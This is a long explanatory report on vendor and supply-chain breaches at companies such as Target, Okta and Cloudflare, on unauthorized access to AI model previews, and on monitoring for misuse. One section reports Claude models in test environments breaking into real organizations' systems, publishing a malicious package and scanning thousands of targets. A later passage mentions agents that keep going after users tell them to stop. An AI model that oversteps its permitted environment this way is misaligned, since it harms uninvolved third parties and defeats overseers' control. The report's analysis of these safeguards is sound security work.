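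The internet security company Cloudflare (2025) reported that the intruder first entered its Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days exploring it. On August 17, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. An intruder had also gone through a supplier's system to reach Cloudflare in 2023, when it was one of the five companies targeted with session tokens from Okta.

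Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for passwords or keys, but some paste them into support messages. It searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them all. It found no suspicious activity connected with those tokens. Larsen and colleagues think the intruder mainly wanted such credentials. Cancelling Drift's tokens stopped further copying, but any password in the stolen text kept working until its owner changed it.

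Those owners could not act until someone told them. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on August 23, six days after the theft and three days after they cancelled the tokens. Cloudflare then took until September 2 to work out what the intruder had taken and notify its own customers. A customer whose password was in a support case was at risk for 16 days without knowing it.

Customers might have prevented much of the damage simply by telling Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from the internet addresses that Drift uses. This restriction would probably have blocked the intruder, who connected from elsewhere. Salesloft publishes Drift's addresses, and advised customers to treat any Drift connection from another address as suspicious. Cloudflare now recommends address limits for all connections to outside companies and advises against giving vendors administrator accounts.

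Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and restored it on September 16. In the meantime, Salesloft replaced credentials, shortened sessions on its internal systems and limited users to the privileges they needed. It also stopped using personal access tokens for its code on GitHub and removed outside collaborators from the account. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, then reconnected them one at a time with new credentials, which it now replaces weekly.

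### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

All the leaks in these five cases were accidents or thefts. A vetted partner may also pass on information deliberately, or because its government requires it. Microsoft has faced this problem in its Active Protections Program (MAPP), the closest older parallel to a gated preview.

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security firms details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before Microsoft releases the fixes. An antivirus company can then prepare its software to recognize attacks on those flaws, which protects customers who are slow to install the fix. Microsoft says partners receive technical details, and occasionally proof-of-concept tools that demonstrate a flaw, and send back data on the attacks they see. Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* describes the entry requirements as objective and measurable, but Microsoft makes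 the final decision on admission, much as Anthropic does.

Microsoft shares confidential details of security flaws with partners under a strict non-disclosure agreement, because the details would also help an attacker. In March 2012, the details of one flaw became public, and Wee (2012), a director at Microsoft, announced an investigation. In May, Wee reported in *MAPP Update* (2012) that Microsoft had concluded that one partner, the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its agreement. Microsoft expelled the firm, which protected later secrets but couldn't undo the leak. It also strengthened its controls, but didn't describe them in the announcement.

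Microsoft later investigated two more suspected leaks. In 2021, attackers began exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software, in the days before it released patches. The same happened in 2025 with SharePoint, its document-sharing software. Lawfare notes that Microsoft had given MAPP partners some details beforehand in both cases. Both campaigns began as narrowly targeted spying by China-based groups and soon became indiscriminate, reaching hundreds of thousands of Exchange servers and probably tens of thousands of SharePoint servers. The SharePoint victims included dozens of government agencies and companies, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025).

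The timing is suspicious, and a coincidence is less likely because it happened twice. But this doesn't prove that a partner leaked anything. Someone had to find these flaws before Microsoft could fix them, and the attackers could have found them independently or learned about them from a source other than MAPP.

Microsoft changed the program in July 2025 without waiting for public proof. It limited what it shares with partners in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesperson said in Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). China is one of those countries, and a private agreement with Microsoft cannot release a Chinese security firm from its legal duty to report vulnerabilities, even if the firm intends to keep them secret.

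The affected firms are still in the program. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, reported that they now get only general written descriptions and no working demonstration code. Microsoft also varies how early its partners hear about a flaw:

| MAPP level | Warning before the repair | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 6 hours, general information only | Includes firms bound by mandatory disclosure laws |
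| Entry+ | 24 hours | New partners not bound by such laws |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced partners with a good record of protecting customers and sharing intelligence |

If a partner leaks the details as soon as it gets them, the level also determines how much time attackers gain before the repair is available. Going from 24 hours to 6 cuts both that time and an honest firm's time to protect its customers by three quarters, and a general description gives the firm less to work with. Chinese hospitals and businesses that depend on these firms may therefore be less well protected, even if no firm leaked anything.

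Microsoft's rule is easy to apply because it depends on a law that anyone can look up rather than on a judgment about a firm's loyalty. But it doesn't protect against a careless or dishonest partner in a country without such a law.

### Six failure patterns

The same few mistakes recur in these cases:

| Failure pattern | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| More access than the task needed | Thieves got from a billing account to Target's cash registers; contractors had administrator rights at several clients |
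| Credentials that outlived their use | Passwords for Snowflake accounts still worked up to four years later |
| Shared or weakly protected accounts | Fazio and Snowflake's customers signed in without a second factor; an Okta service account's password ended up in an employee's personal profile |
| Support tools that reach customer data | Both Okta breaches; the theft of Cloudflare's support cases |
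| Connections nobody watched | Target's team ignored alerts; Okta searched for the wrong log entries; Salesloft missed an intruder for months |
| Partners under conflicting duties | Some MAPP partners had to report flaws to their governments |

Support tools are probably the easiest of these to overlook, because a company may not think of its help desk as a place where it stores secrets. Customers send the help desk passwords, session recordings and, as Discord found, photos of their IDs. At the hospital-software company, a tester whose automated tool has stopped working might paste its settings, including the API key, into a support ticket.

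A supplier's line of work is also a poor guide to how much damage it can do. A refrigeration contractor and a website's chat tool both sound harmless. Companies would do better to rank suppliers by what someone who stole their credentials could reach. Target's security team could have tested this by signing in with a contractor's account and seeing which systems they could get into.

Companies were also often slow to discover a breach on their own. Target learned of its breach from the Department of Justice, Okta learned of its 2023 breach from three customers, and Cloudflare heard from its suppliers. The exception was the breach that Okta's own alert detected in January 2022, which turned out to be the smallest of the five. Early detection may have kept it small, but five cases are too few to prove this, and the intruder had also failed a second-factor check. Still, companies should make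 it easy for outsiders to report a suspected breach, and should take such reports seriously even when the problem seems to be on the outsider's side.

No single control would have stopped all of these breaches. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* recommends multi-factor sign-in, removing inactive accounts and writing security requirements into vendors' contracts. Multi-factor sign-in would probably have prevented the thefts from many of Snowflake's customers and might have kept the thieves out of Target. It would not have stopped attackers from using stolen session tokens or the Drift tokens, which work without anyone signing in. To guard against stolen tokens, a company needs to limit where a token works and what it can reach, and to notice when a chat tool that normally handles a few records at a time copies thousands of support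 cases.

Contracts offer limited protection because they mostly take effect after the damage is done. Okta could drop Sitel and Microsoft could expel DPTech, but only after the breach. A contract helps more if it gives the customer rights it can use earlier, such as the right to manage the supplier's devices or to be told of a suspected break-in within a day. Okta imposed device management on its support contractors in 2022. Even a good contract cannot resolve a conflict with the law where the partner operates, so a company that shares secrets with a partner in that position can only decide how much to share and how early.

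## Leaks from model previews

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks. A person close to the group said it first used the model on April 7, the day Anthropic announced that it would share the model with only a few companies. The group got in with a contractor's access, as the thieves at Target did.

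Almost everything the public knows about how they did it comes from one anonymous person. Later accounts often mix the person's claims with Anthropic's statements and outside experts' guesses.

### What Anthropic confirmed

At first, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026). A vendor environment is a computer system that Anthropic reserves for outside firms, a small number of which help develop its models. The next day, Anthropic said it had so far found no breach beyond that environment and no sign that anyone had got into its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

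Neither statement confirmed the report. The clearest confirmation came secondhand on April 28, in a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's cybersecurity center. According to the bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had revoked the unauthorized access and had no other concerns about access control. This implies that someone did have unauthorized access, so Bloomberg's central claim seems to be right. If the group's access began on April 7, it lasted between two and three weeks.

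Unnamed sources quoted in Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* linked the activity to an outside development platform rather than the API that customers use. This fits Anthropic's mention of a vendor environment and suggests that the group did not get access through a Glasswing partner. If so, stricter checks on partners would not have stopped the group, because the weak point was a supplier that Anthropic had hired.

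### What the source told Bloomberg

The group's members belonged to a private Discord channel, where they hunted for information about unreleased AI models. The source showed screenshots and a live demonstration of the model to Bloomberg, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group had working access that day, but weaker evidence of when the access began or what the group had done with it. Those details depend largely on the source's word.

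The source and the contractor were the same person, according to a longer extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. They had evaluated Anthropic's models for a company, which Bloomberg did not name for security reasons, and that work had given them permission to use some of Anthropic's models and evaluation software. The source was therefore describing their own conduct and had good reason to make it sound harmless.

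If the account is accurate, the person was a known user with a genuine account, so identity proofing and authentication could both have worked perfectly. The failure was in authorization, because someone permitted to use certain models could also use one that Anthropic was keeping from nearly everyone. The source said the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models too. Perhaps the vendor environment checked whether a person was an approved evaluator, but not which models that evaluator needed.

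It is also unclear whether the contractor still had the job. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* describes a current employee of the contracting firm, while the extract on Slashdot mentions only contract work the person had done. If the work had ended, someone had also failed to remove a former worker's access, a separate mistake that needs a different remedy.

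Anthropic now checks whether a workspace has been granted access. This check would probably have stopped the contractor if it had covered the vendor environment in April. But Anthropic publishes this rule for customers, and it is unclear whether its suppliers' systems follow it.

### Mercor's part

The source said the group had also used information from a recent data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps several leading developers train their models. The information concerned Anthropic's past practices and helped the group find the model.

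The source didn't say that the contractor worked for Mercor. The account involves a breach at one supplier and a worker's access at another company, which Bloomberg didn't name. Anthropic's statements to AFP and CBS News didn't mention Mercor, so the source is the only evidence for the link.

The link is plausible, since attackers often use what they steal from one company to get into another. For example, an intruder used session tokens stolen from Okta to get into Cloudflare. But the information from Mercor should have been useless without permission to use the model. Saltzer and Schroeder called this design principle "open design", meaning that a system should stay secure even when outsiders know how it works. A developer cannot prevent every supplier leak, but it can check that nothing important depends on such details staying secret.

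### Was the use harmless?

According to the source, the group wanted to play with new models and did not want to cause damage. Its members gave Mythos Preview tasks such as building simple websites and sent it no prompts about cybersecurity. They chose such tasks partly to avoid Anthropic's attention.

The source's reassurance may well be true, since someone planning an attack would have had little reason to demonstrate the model to a journalist. But the source could reliably describe only their own use and what the others had shown them. Their explanation also weakens the reassurance a little, because people who avoid security prompts to escape notice might behave differently once they feel safe.

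Anthropic could probably check the claim that the group built only simple websites better than anyone, if it or the vendor kept records of the group's prompts. It doesn't seem to have published the contents of any such records. If the claim is true, a filter for dangerous requests would have flagged nothing, and the only warning sign would have been that unauthorized people were using the model.

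### Three people or a handful?

Cal-CSIC reported three unauthorized users, citing public reporting. Its bulletin refers to a Reuters story, but Reuters wrote of "a handful" of users, as reprinted in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). A handful could mean three, and the exact number may have come from the security company Palo Alto Networks, which Cal-CSIC also listed as a source on the incident.

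The bulletin's figure of three is best treated as unconfirmed, because the bulletin dates the model's release a week too late, to April 14, and includes a warning that Cal-CSIC does not guarantee its accuracy. The statement that Anthropic had revoked the access is more reliable, because Cal-CSIC attributed it to Anthropic, which had good reason to correct it if it was wrong.

Cal-CSIC concluded that preview environments and vendor portals are part of the risk when a developer shares a very capable model with outside partners. The incident did not change its view of what the model could do.

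### What commentators inferred

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software firm Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable. He said that thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 companies in the preview, and that each company Anthropic added made a leak more likely (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

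His reasoning is sound about previews in general, but it doesn't explain this leak very well. The group apparently got in through a supplier that worked on the models, so it might have done so even if Anthropic had admitted only one partner. A developer that counts only its partners' employees will underestimate how many people could reach the model.

Lindner also said that if a random online forum had got access, China must already have it. He offered no direct evidence. A government's hackers are presumably more skilled than hobbyists, but this group's main advantage was a member with legitimate access to Anthropic's models. A government could recruit or impersonate such a person, so Lindner may be right, but the incident doesn't prove it.

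Techopedia's writer blamed the possible breach on an external vendor's carelessness. That may be right, but if Anthropic decided which models the vendor's workers could reach, much of the fault would be its own. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, emphasizes that the group used ordinary, well-known techniques, and recommends closer scrutiny of AI vendors.

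The incident was embarrassing. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) contrasts the group with CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The incident was also Anthropic's second lapse involving the model in a month. In the first, Anthropic left details about Mythos in a publicly accessible database, which is how Fortune learned that the model existed.

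The public accounts describe people using a hosted model, and none reports that the weights left Anthropic's control. Some headlines said the group had "leaked" the model, which could suggest that the group had copied the weights.

### What Anthropic never disclosed

By early December, Anthropic did not appear to have published the results of its investigation. The following points remained unclear:

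- which vendor was involved, and whether it still works for Anthropic
- how many people used the model, and whether they shared the contractor's credentials
- whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked about it
- on which day the access ended
- what Anthropic's own records show about the group's prompts
- whether the group really could use other unreleased models.

Okta, by contrast, published a timeline of its January 2022 breach that was exact to the minute, which other companies could learn from. Anthropic could have said how long detection took and what kind of check failed without helping an attacker, though it had reason to withhold a more detailed account that might have helped someone repeat the intrusion.

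### LLaMA's weights, 2023

The best-known earlier leak was of the weights themselves. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Meta reviewed the applications case by case and allowed only noncommercial research. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files.

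Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but it couldn't remove the ones people had already saved. About a week after the leak, a programmer released software that could run the smallest version of the model on a laptop. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to criticize how few precautions it had taken.

Meta's checks on applicants could only slow the spread of the files, since one dishonest recipient could make them public. The leak seems to have done modest damage, because LLaMA was not especially dangerous, and many researchers and hobbyists found it useful. In July, Meta published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses. A leak would be much more serious if the model could write working exploits.

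### Mistral's early customer, 2024

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model from Mistral, a French AI developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed the connection, saying that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had distributed to selected customers when it was starting out.

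The customer had presumably passed whatever checks Mistral made, but one of the customer's employees leaked the files. Mensch took the leak lightly and suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. Mistral had little to lose, because the model was already out of date and the company published the weights of many of its models.

Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a file's origin. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the developer can tell which customer leaked it. This may discourage a careful employee from sharing the files, but it can't retrieve files that have leaked.

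### The Sora protest, 2024

OpenAI gave hundreds of artists free early access to Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions. On November 26, 2024, some of the testers put a page on Hugging Face that let anyone generate videos with Sora through the testers' access. In an open letter, they complained that OpenAI was using artists as unpaid testers and for publicity, and that OpenAI had to approve their videos before they could share them. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that testers had no obligation to give feedback.

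OpenAI suspended access for all the artists after about three hours, which disabled the page but also shut out testers who had nothing to do with the protest. OpenAI released Sora to paying customers in several countries less than two weeks later, so the protest revealed the model only slightly early.

The page worked as a confused deputy, since it had permission to use Sora and passed on requests from visitors who didn't. Separate credentials with low limits for each tester would have helped, because OpenAI could have cancelled only the ones behind the page, and the page would soon have reached its limit on videos. A stronger sign-in would not have helped, because the testers were authorized and shared their access on purpose.

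OpenAI cut off Sora's testers within hours, but they wanted attention. The Mythos group, which tried to avoid notice, says it kept its access for at least two weeks. The Sora case is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a developer would notice a leak that intruders try to hide.

### A test environment connected to the internet, 2026

In the July 2026 incidents, models got out of a test environment and into other organizations' systems, rather than outsiders gaining access to a model. The cause was again that a partner's system didn't work the way Anthropic thought it did.

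Irregular, the outside lab that later tested GPT-6 Cyber, also builds security tests for Anthropic. In a typical test, Claude tries to break into another machine on a practice network and find hidden text. The models run without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic told Claude that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet. The company blamed a misunderstanding with its partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

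On July 30, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to an August 10 letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, describes what happened:

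- one model got into a working company database
- one published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded
- one scanned about 9,000 targets.

Three incidents occurred in about 141,000 runs, or roughly 1 in 47,000, but a single run can affect many people who never agreed to take part in a test.

Anthropic started its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so it had gone unreported for about three months. As with Target and Okta, news from outside the company prompted the discovery.

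The first review also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, in a set of runs that its search had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cyber tests. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This result is more convincing than the first review's because the search was much broader, but it still depended on a Claude model to judge what other Claude models had done.

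All four incidents happened in tests that Irregular had built, but Irregular was not solely to blame. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the first three partly to a failure of operational security, meaning the everyday precautions that keep a system safe, and partly to the models' behavior, including their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Either cause alone might have done less damage, because a cautious model would have stopped when it realized that its targets were real, and a disconnected network would have contained a reckless model.

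Anthropic disclosed much more about these incidents than about the Mythos Preview intrusion, but Rep. Casar's office called its response to the August letter insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs or said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

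### Matching failures to controls

The table compares these cases with the company breaches, using the six failure patterns found in those breaches plus two that matter more for AI models.

| Failure pattern | Company case | Preview case | Published control |
|---|---|---|---|
| More access than the task needs | A billing account gave thieves a way into Target | Mythos Preview, if the contractor's account is accurate | Anthropic ties each grant to chosen workspaces or roles |
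| Credentials that outlive their use | Old passwords for Snowflake accounts | None confirmed; Mythos Preview if the contractor's job had ended | Seven-day API keys; tokens that last an hour by default |
| Shared or weakly protected accounts | Fazio's account had only a password | Sora, where testers shared access on purpose | Security keys against theft; OpenAI's contract terms against sharing |
| Support tools that reach customer data | Both Okta breaches | None known | Anthropic views ID images on Persona's platform and doesn't copy them to its own systems |
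| Connections nobody watches | Salesloft missed an intruder for months | Probably Mythos Preview | Anthropic retains data from Mythos-class models for safety monitoring, with some exemptions |
| Partners under conflicting duties | Some firms in Microsoft's early-warning program | None known | Microsoft gives these firms less detail and less notice |
| Recipients who pass on secrets | DPTech, which Microsoft expelled | LLaMA and Mistral | Hosted access, which keeps the weights out of partners' hands |
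| Systems that people wrongly think are isolated | Target's billing system | Irregular's test environment | Applicants for Anthropic's two higher tiers attest to controls on outbound connections |

A partner's attestation about network connections is a weak control because the partner can be mistaken, as Anthropic was about Irregular's test environment. A better control would be to try to reach an outside address from the environment before each test and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds.

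Previews may still be vulnerable to the failures in the rows without a preview case. The main cyber previews are less than a year old, while companies have been hiring suppliers for decades. Developers may also know of cases they haven't made public.

The comparison with company breaches does not extend to what a developer can do afterwards. Meta couldn't recall LLaMA's weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model indefinitely without Meta seeing the prompts. Hosted access is more like Drift's tokens, which Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel. If an intruder sends a hosted model 200 requests a day and the developer cuts off access after 14 days, the intruder has 2,800 answers and can't get any more. If the developer or its vendor kept the records, someone can read all 2,800 answers to find out what the intruder learned.

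Because the intruder keeps those answers, the developer also has to search the records for unrepaired flaws and warn the maintainers of the affected software. It has to save the records before they are deleted. Under a 30-day retention rule, for example, prompts from April 7 would disappear on May 7.

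## Monitoring use and withdrawing access

A thief who signs in with a tester's credential still passes the earlier checks, so only the thief's later activity can reveal the theft. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that by September the company had seen people misuse credentials stolen from its business customers, and that such cases are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behavior. At the hospital company, that might be an account that is suddenly active all night, or one whose requests shift from the medicine-ordering program to a stranger's network.

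### Misuse spread over many sessions

An approved user can also split harmful work across conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software. In a later conversation, they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect, though an honest analyst could ask about any of these.

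Some attacks involve many steps. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, recounts an operation against roughly 50 organizations that Anthropic described in its September threat report. One AI agent in the operation handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Monitoring over time can also catch an honest user's agent that goes too far, for instance by continuing after the user tells it to stop.

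A monitoring system can find these patterns only if it has a record of earlier requests. Many business customers had zero-data-retention contracts, which left no such record. Much of the argument in 2026 was about who should keep these records.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, the day it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and answers for these models be kept for 30 days on every platform. Most customers were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their data, but organizations with zero data retention had to give that up wherever they wanted to use the new models.

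Automated systems examine the stored data. By default, no Anthropic employee can read it. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

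Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days, which would be short for a slow intrusion. Salesloft's intruder was active for about five months before anyone cancelled the stolen tokens. Under a 30-day rule, the records of the first four months would have been gone by then.

But even 30 days was too long for many customers. A bank that accepted the rule had to treat Anthropic as a new data supplier, which meant notifying its own customers and rewriting contracts. Some companies also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers lack the clearance that the companies' own reviewers have. InfoQ (2026) noted that other teams had chosen Amazon Bedrock because their data never left AWS.

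Many businesses and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to use Fable 5. The foundation would have had to expose its private test questions to run its verified tests on the model. Stored records can also end up in court. In 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data.

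In an August risk report, Anthropic had called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span many requests, but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

### Two systems for customer-held records

OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, as described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, and its staff review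 them, because the law requires it to report such material.

The next day, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff wrote on X that his company had been working with more than 100 customers on monitoring within their own infrastructure. According to The Stack, he thought the two companies had reached the same conclusion and solution.

Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypt them with their own keys and decide who may open them. Automated systems search a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The customer receives each flag as a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can load these cases into the software it already uses for other alerts,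 then look up the underlying conversations in its own storage.

| Arrangement | Who holds the records | Which people can read them | Who gets the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard 30 days | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | Approved reviewers, mainly after a flag | The company that runs the monitoring |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer's staff | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
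| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer's staff | The customer |

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia compared OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's June rule. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the vendor to keep the alert. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

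In both systems, the developer promises that its employees cannot see the content, but its software still has to decrypt and read the content to scan it. Whether this should satisfy customers depends on what the software can send out, and as of early September neither company had published an independent audit. Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, discusses possible technical guarantees in a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, including remote attestation, in which a computer proves to an outsider which program it is running. Tetali lists software updates among the difficulties, presumably because a customer who has checked one version must then check the next.

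### What is in service in December 2026

The 30-day rule is still the default for all Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onward, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has been in public beta since late November. Pogorelec reports that eligible customers can use it through Anthropic's platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google's service, and that Microsoft will follow. On the Amazon and Google services, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment.

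Anthropic has also let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention while they wait, but only for their own internal business applications. After December 31, AWS will end this on Bedrock and keep all such traffic for up to 30 days.

Private Safety Processing now appears in OpenAI's developer documentation. To use it with zero data retention, customers must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention, which limits the promise it made in August.

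### Why most alerts are false

Most alerts about stolen accounts will be false, even if the detector is good. In a hypothetical example, a developer monitors 10,000 accounts, and thieves control 5 of them. A detector that flags 90% of stolen accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would produce about 100 false alerts and 4 or 5 correct ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | 5 | 4.5 |
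| Honest | 9,995 | about 100 |

share of alerts that are real = 4.5 / (4.5 + 99.95) ≈ 4.3%

About 4 in 100 alerts are real, because there are 1,999 legitimate accounts for every stolen one. Catching all five stolen accounts would raise that share only to about 5 in 100, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 31 in 100.

Automatically closing every flagged account would lock out about 100 honest customers to stop four or five thieves. It would make more sense for the developer to first end the session and ask the user to sign in again with a security key. This takes an honest tester about a minute and stops a thief who has only a copied token. If this check had the same error rates as the original flagging and its errors were independent, about four stolen accounts and one honest one would fail both, but roughly one thief in five would now escape. Automated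 tools have no one to touch a security key, so someone at the company would have to check those by hand.

Numbers like these also affect whether alerts should be reviewed centrally or locally. Suppose the 10,000 accounts belong to 200 partners with 50 accounts each. The partners together get about 104 alerts, or one for every two partners, and at least 195 partners never see a real one. Partners' staff may learn to ignore alerts, as Target's may have done. A central team at the developer would see all 104 and could learn what the real ones have in common.

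But a partner can often resolve an alert much faster than Anthropic can. If the hospital company's security team sees that a tester's account was active at 3 a.m., it can phone the tester to ask whether she was working late, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess from the prompts.

### When the partner is the suspect

Sending the alerts to the partner works well when credentials are stolen, since the partner is the victim and wants the thief out. It works less well if the culprit is an employee, because the alert may reach that person or a friend. The hospital company could reduce this risk by sending alerts to security staff outside the red team.

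The arrangement is weakest when the partner itself is misusing the model. If the outside testing firm attacked networks without their owners' permission, on its director's orders, any alert about the attacks would go to the firm, which would also hold the records needed to prove them. OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity and could suspend the account. Anthropic's September announcement describes flags going directly to customers and does not say whether Anthropic gets a copy. Anthropic's filters would still check each incoming request, and it keeps the results of such checks even under zero data retention. But it might miss patterns across requests, and detecting those patterns was the reason for keeping records.

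Comparing customers may also become harder. Anthropic found the 24,000 fraudulent accounts described earlier partly by noticing details they shared, such as payment methods. The developer keeps payment records, but the prompts would be spread across many customers' storage, and neither company said in its announcement whether its system can search across them.

Review by a customer's own staff seems adequate for a bank that uses Fable to summarize contracts, but less so for a team whose tier permits working exploits. In October, the Cyber Verification Program required human review of flags by default, but Anthropic also planned to let eligible members store their own records once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards arrived. A compromise would be to require partners to answer each serious alert in writing within, say, two days, and to suspend their access if they didn't. The answer could explain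 what happened without quoting any prompts. A dishonest partner could still lie, but there would be a written record of its answer, given under a contract.

### Expiry dates and access reviews

Most withdrawals happen because people change jobs or their projects or contracts end, not because of misuse. An administrator can prepare for this by giving each permission an end date. A consultant whose project finishes on June 30 would lose access that day and have to request an extension to keep it longer. If the contractor in the Mythos Preview incident had already finished the work, an end date might have prevented it.

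Permanent staff need periodic reviews instead. Every three months, say, the leader of the red team could get a list of everyone in the workspace, with the date each person last used the model, and confirm who still needs it. If administrators overlook *k* departures a month and the company holds a review every *M* months,

unneeded accounts just before a review = *k* × *M*

If two accounts a month are left open by mistake, at most 6 will build up between quarterly reviews and 24 between yearly ones, provided the leader reads the list. A busy leader with 70 names to check will be tempted to approve them all, so it is safer to remove anyone the leader does not confirm.

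Anthropic's seat limit may unintentionally lead organizations to remove some unneeded accounts. With all 75 seats full, the hospital company cannot add a replacement tester until it removes the account of the one who left. Defense Access has no default limit, so unneeded accounts can pile up there unnoticed.

Access has to end as soon as a person leaves, and people usually cause most of the delay. If a manager takes three days to report a departure and the software takes another hour to apply the change, the former employee keeps access for 73 hours. Faster software could save only one of those hours, while connecting the personnel system to the login system would save far more.

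### Ending sessions immediately

Disabling an account prevents the next sign-in but may leave existing sessions open. An intruder who is already inside may also have created a new key or started an agent. At the hospital company, cutting off a stolen account would mean:

1. disabling the account
2. ending its open sessions and cancelling its tokens
3. cancelling every key the account created, and any other key the intruder could have read
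4. stopping agents and scheduled jobs that run under its authority
5. checking for new members, keys or rules that the intruder may have added.

The order of the steps matters because an intruder with an open session could undo later ones. The company must also withdraw access outside the Console, such as through a linked cloud account or a coding tool.

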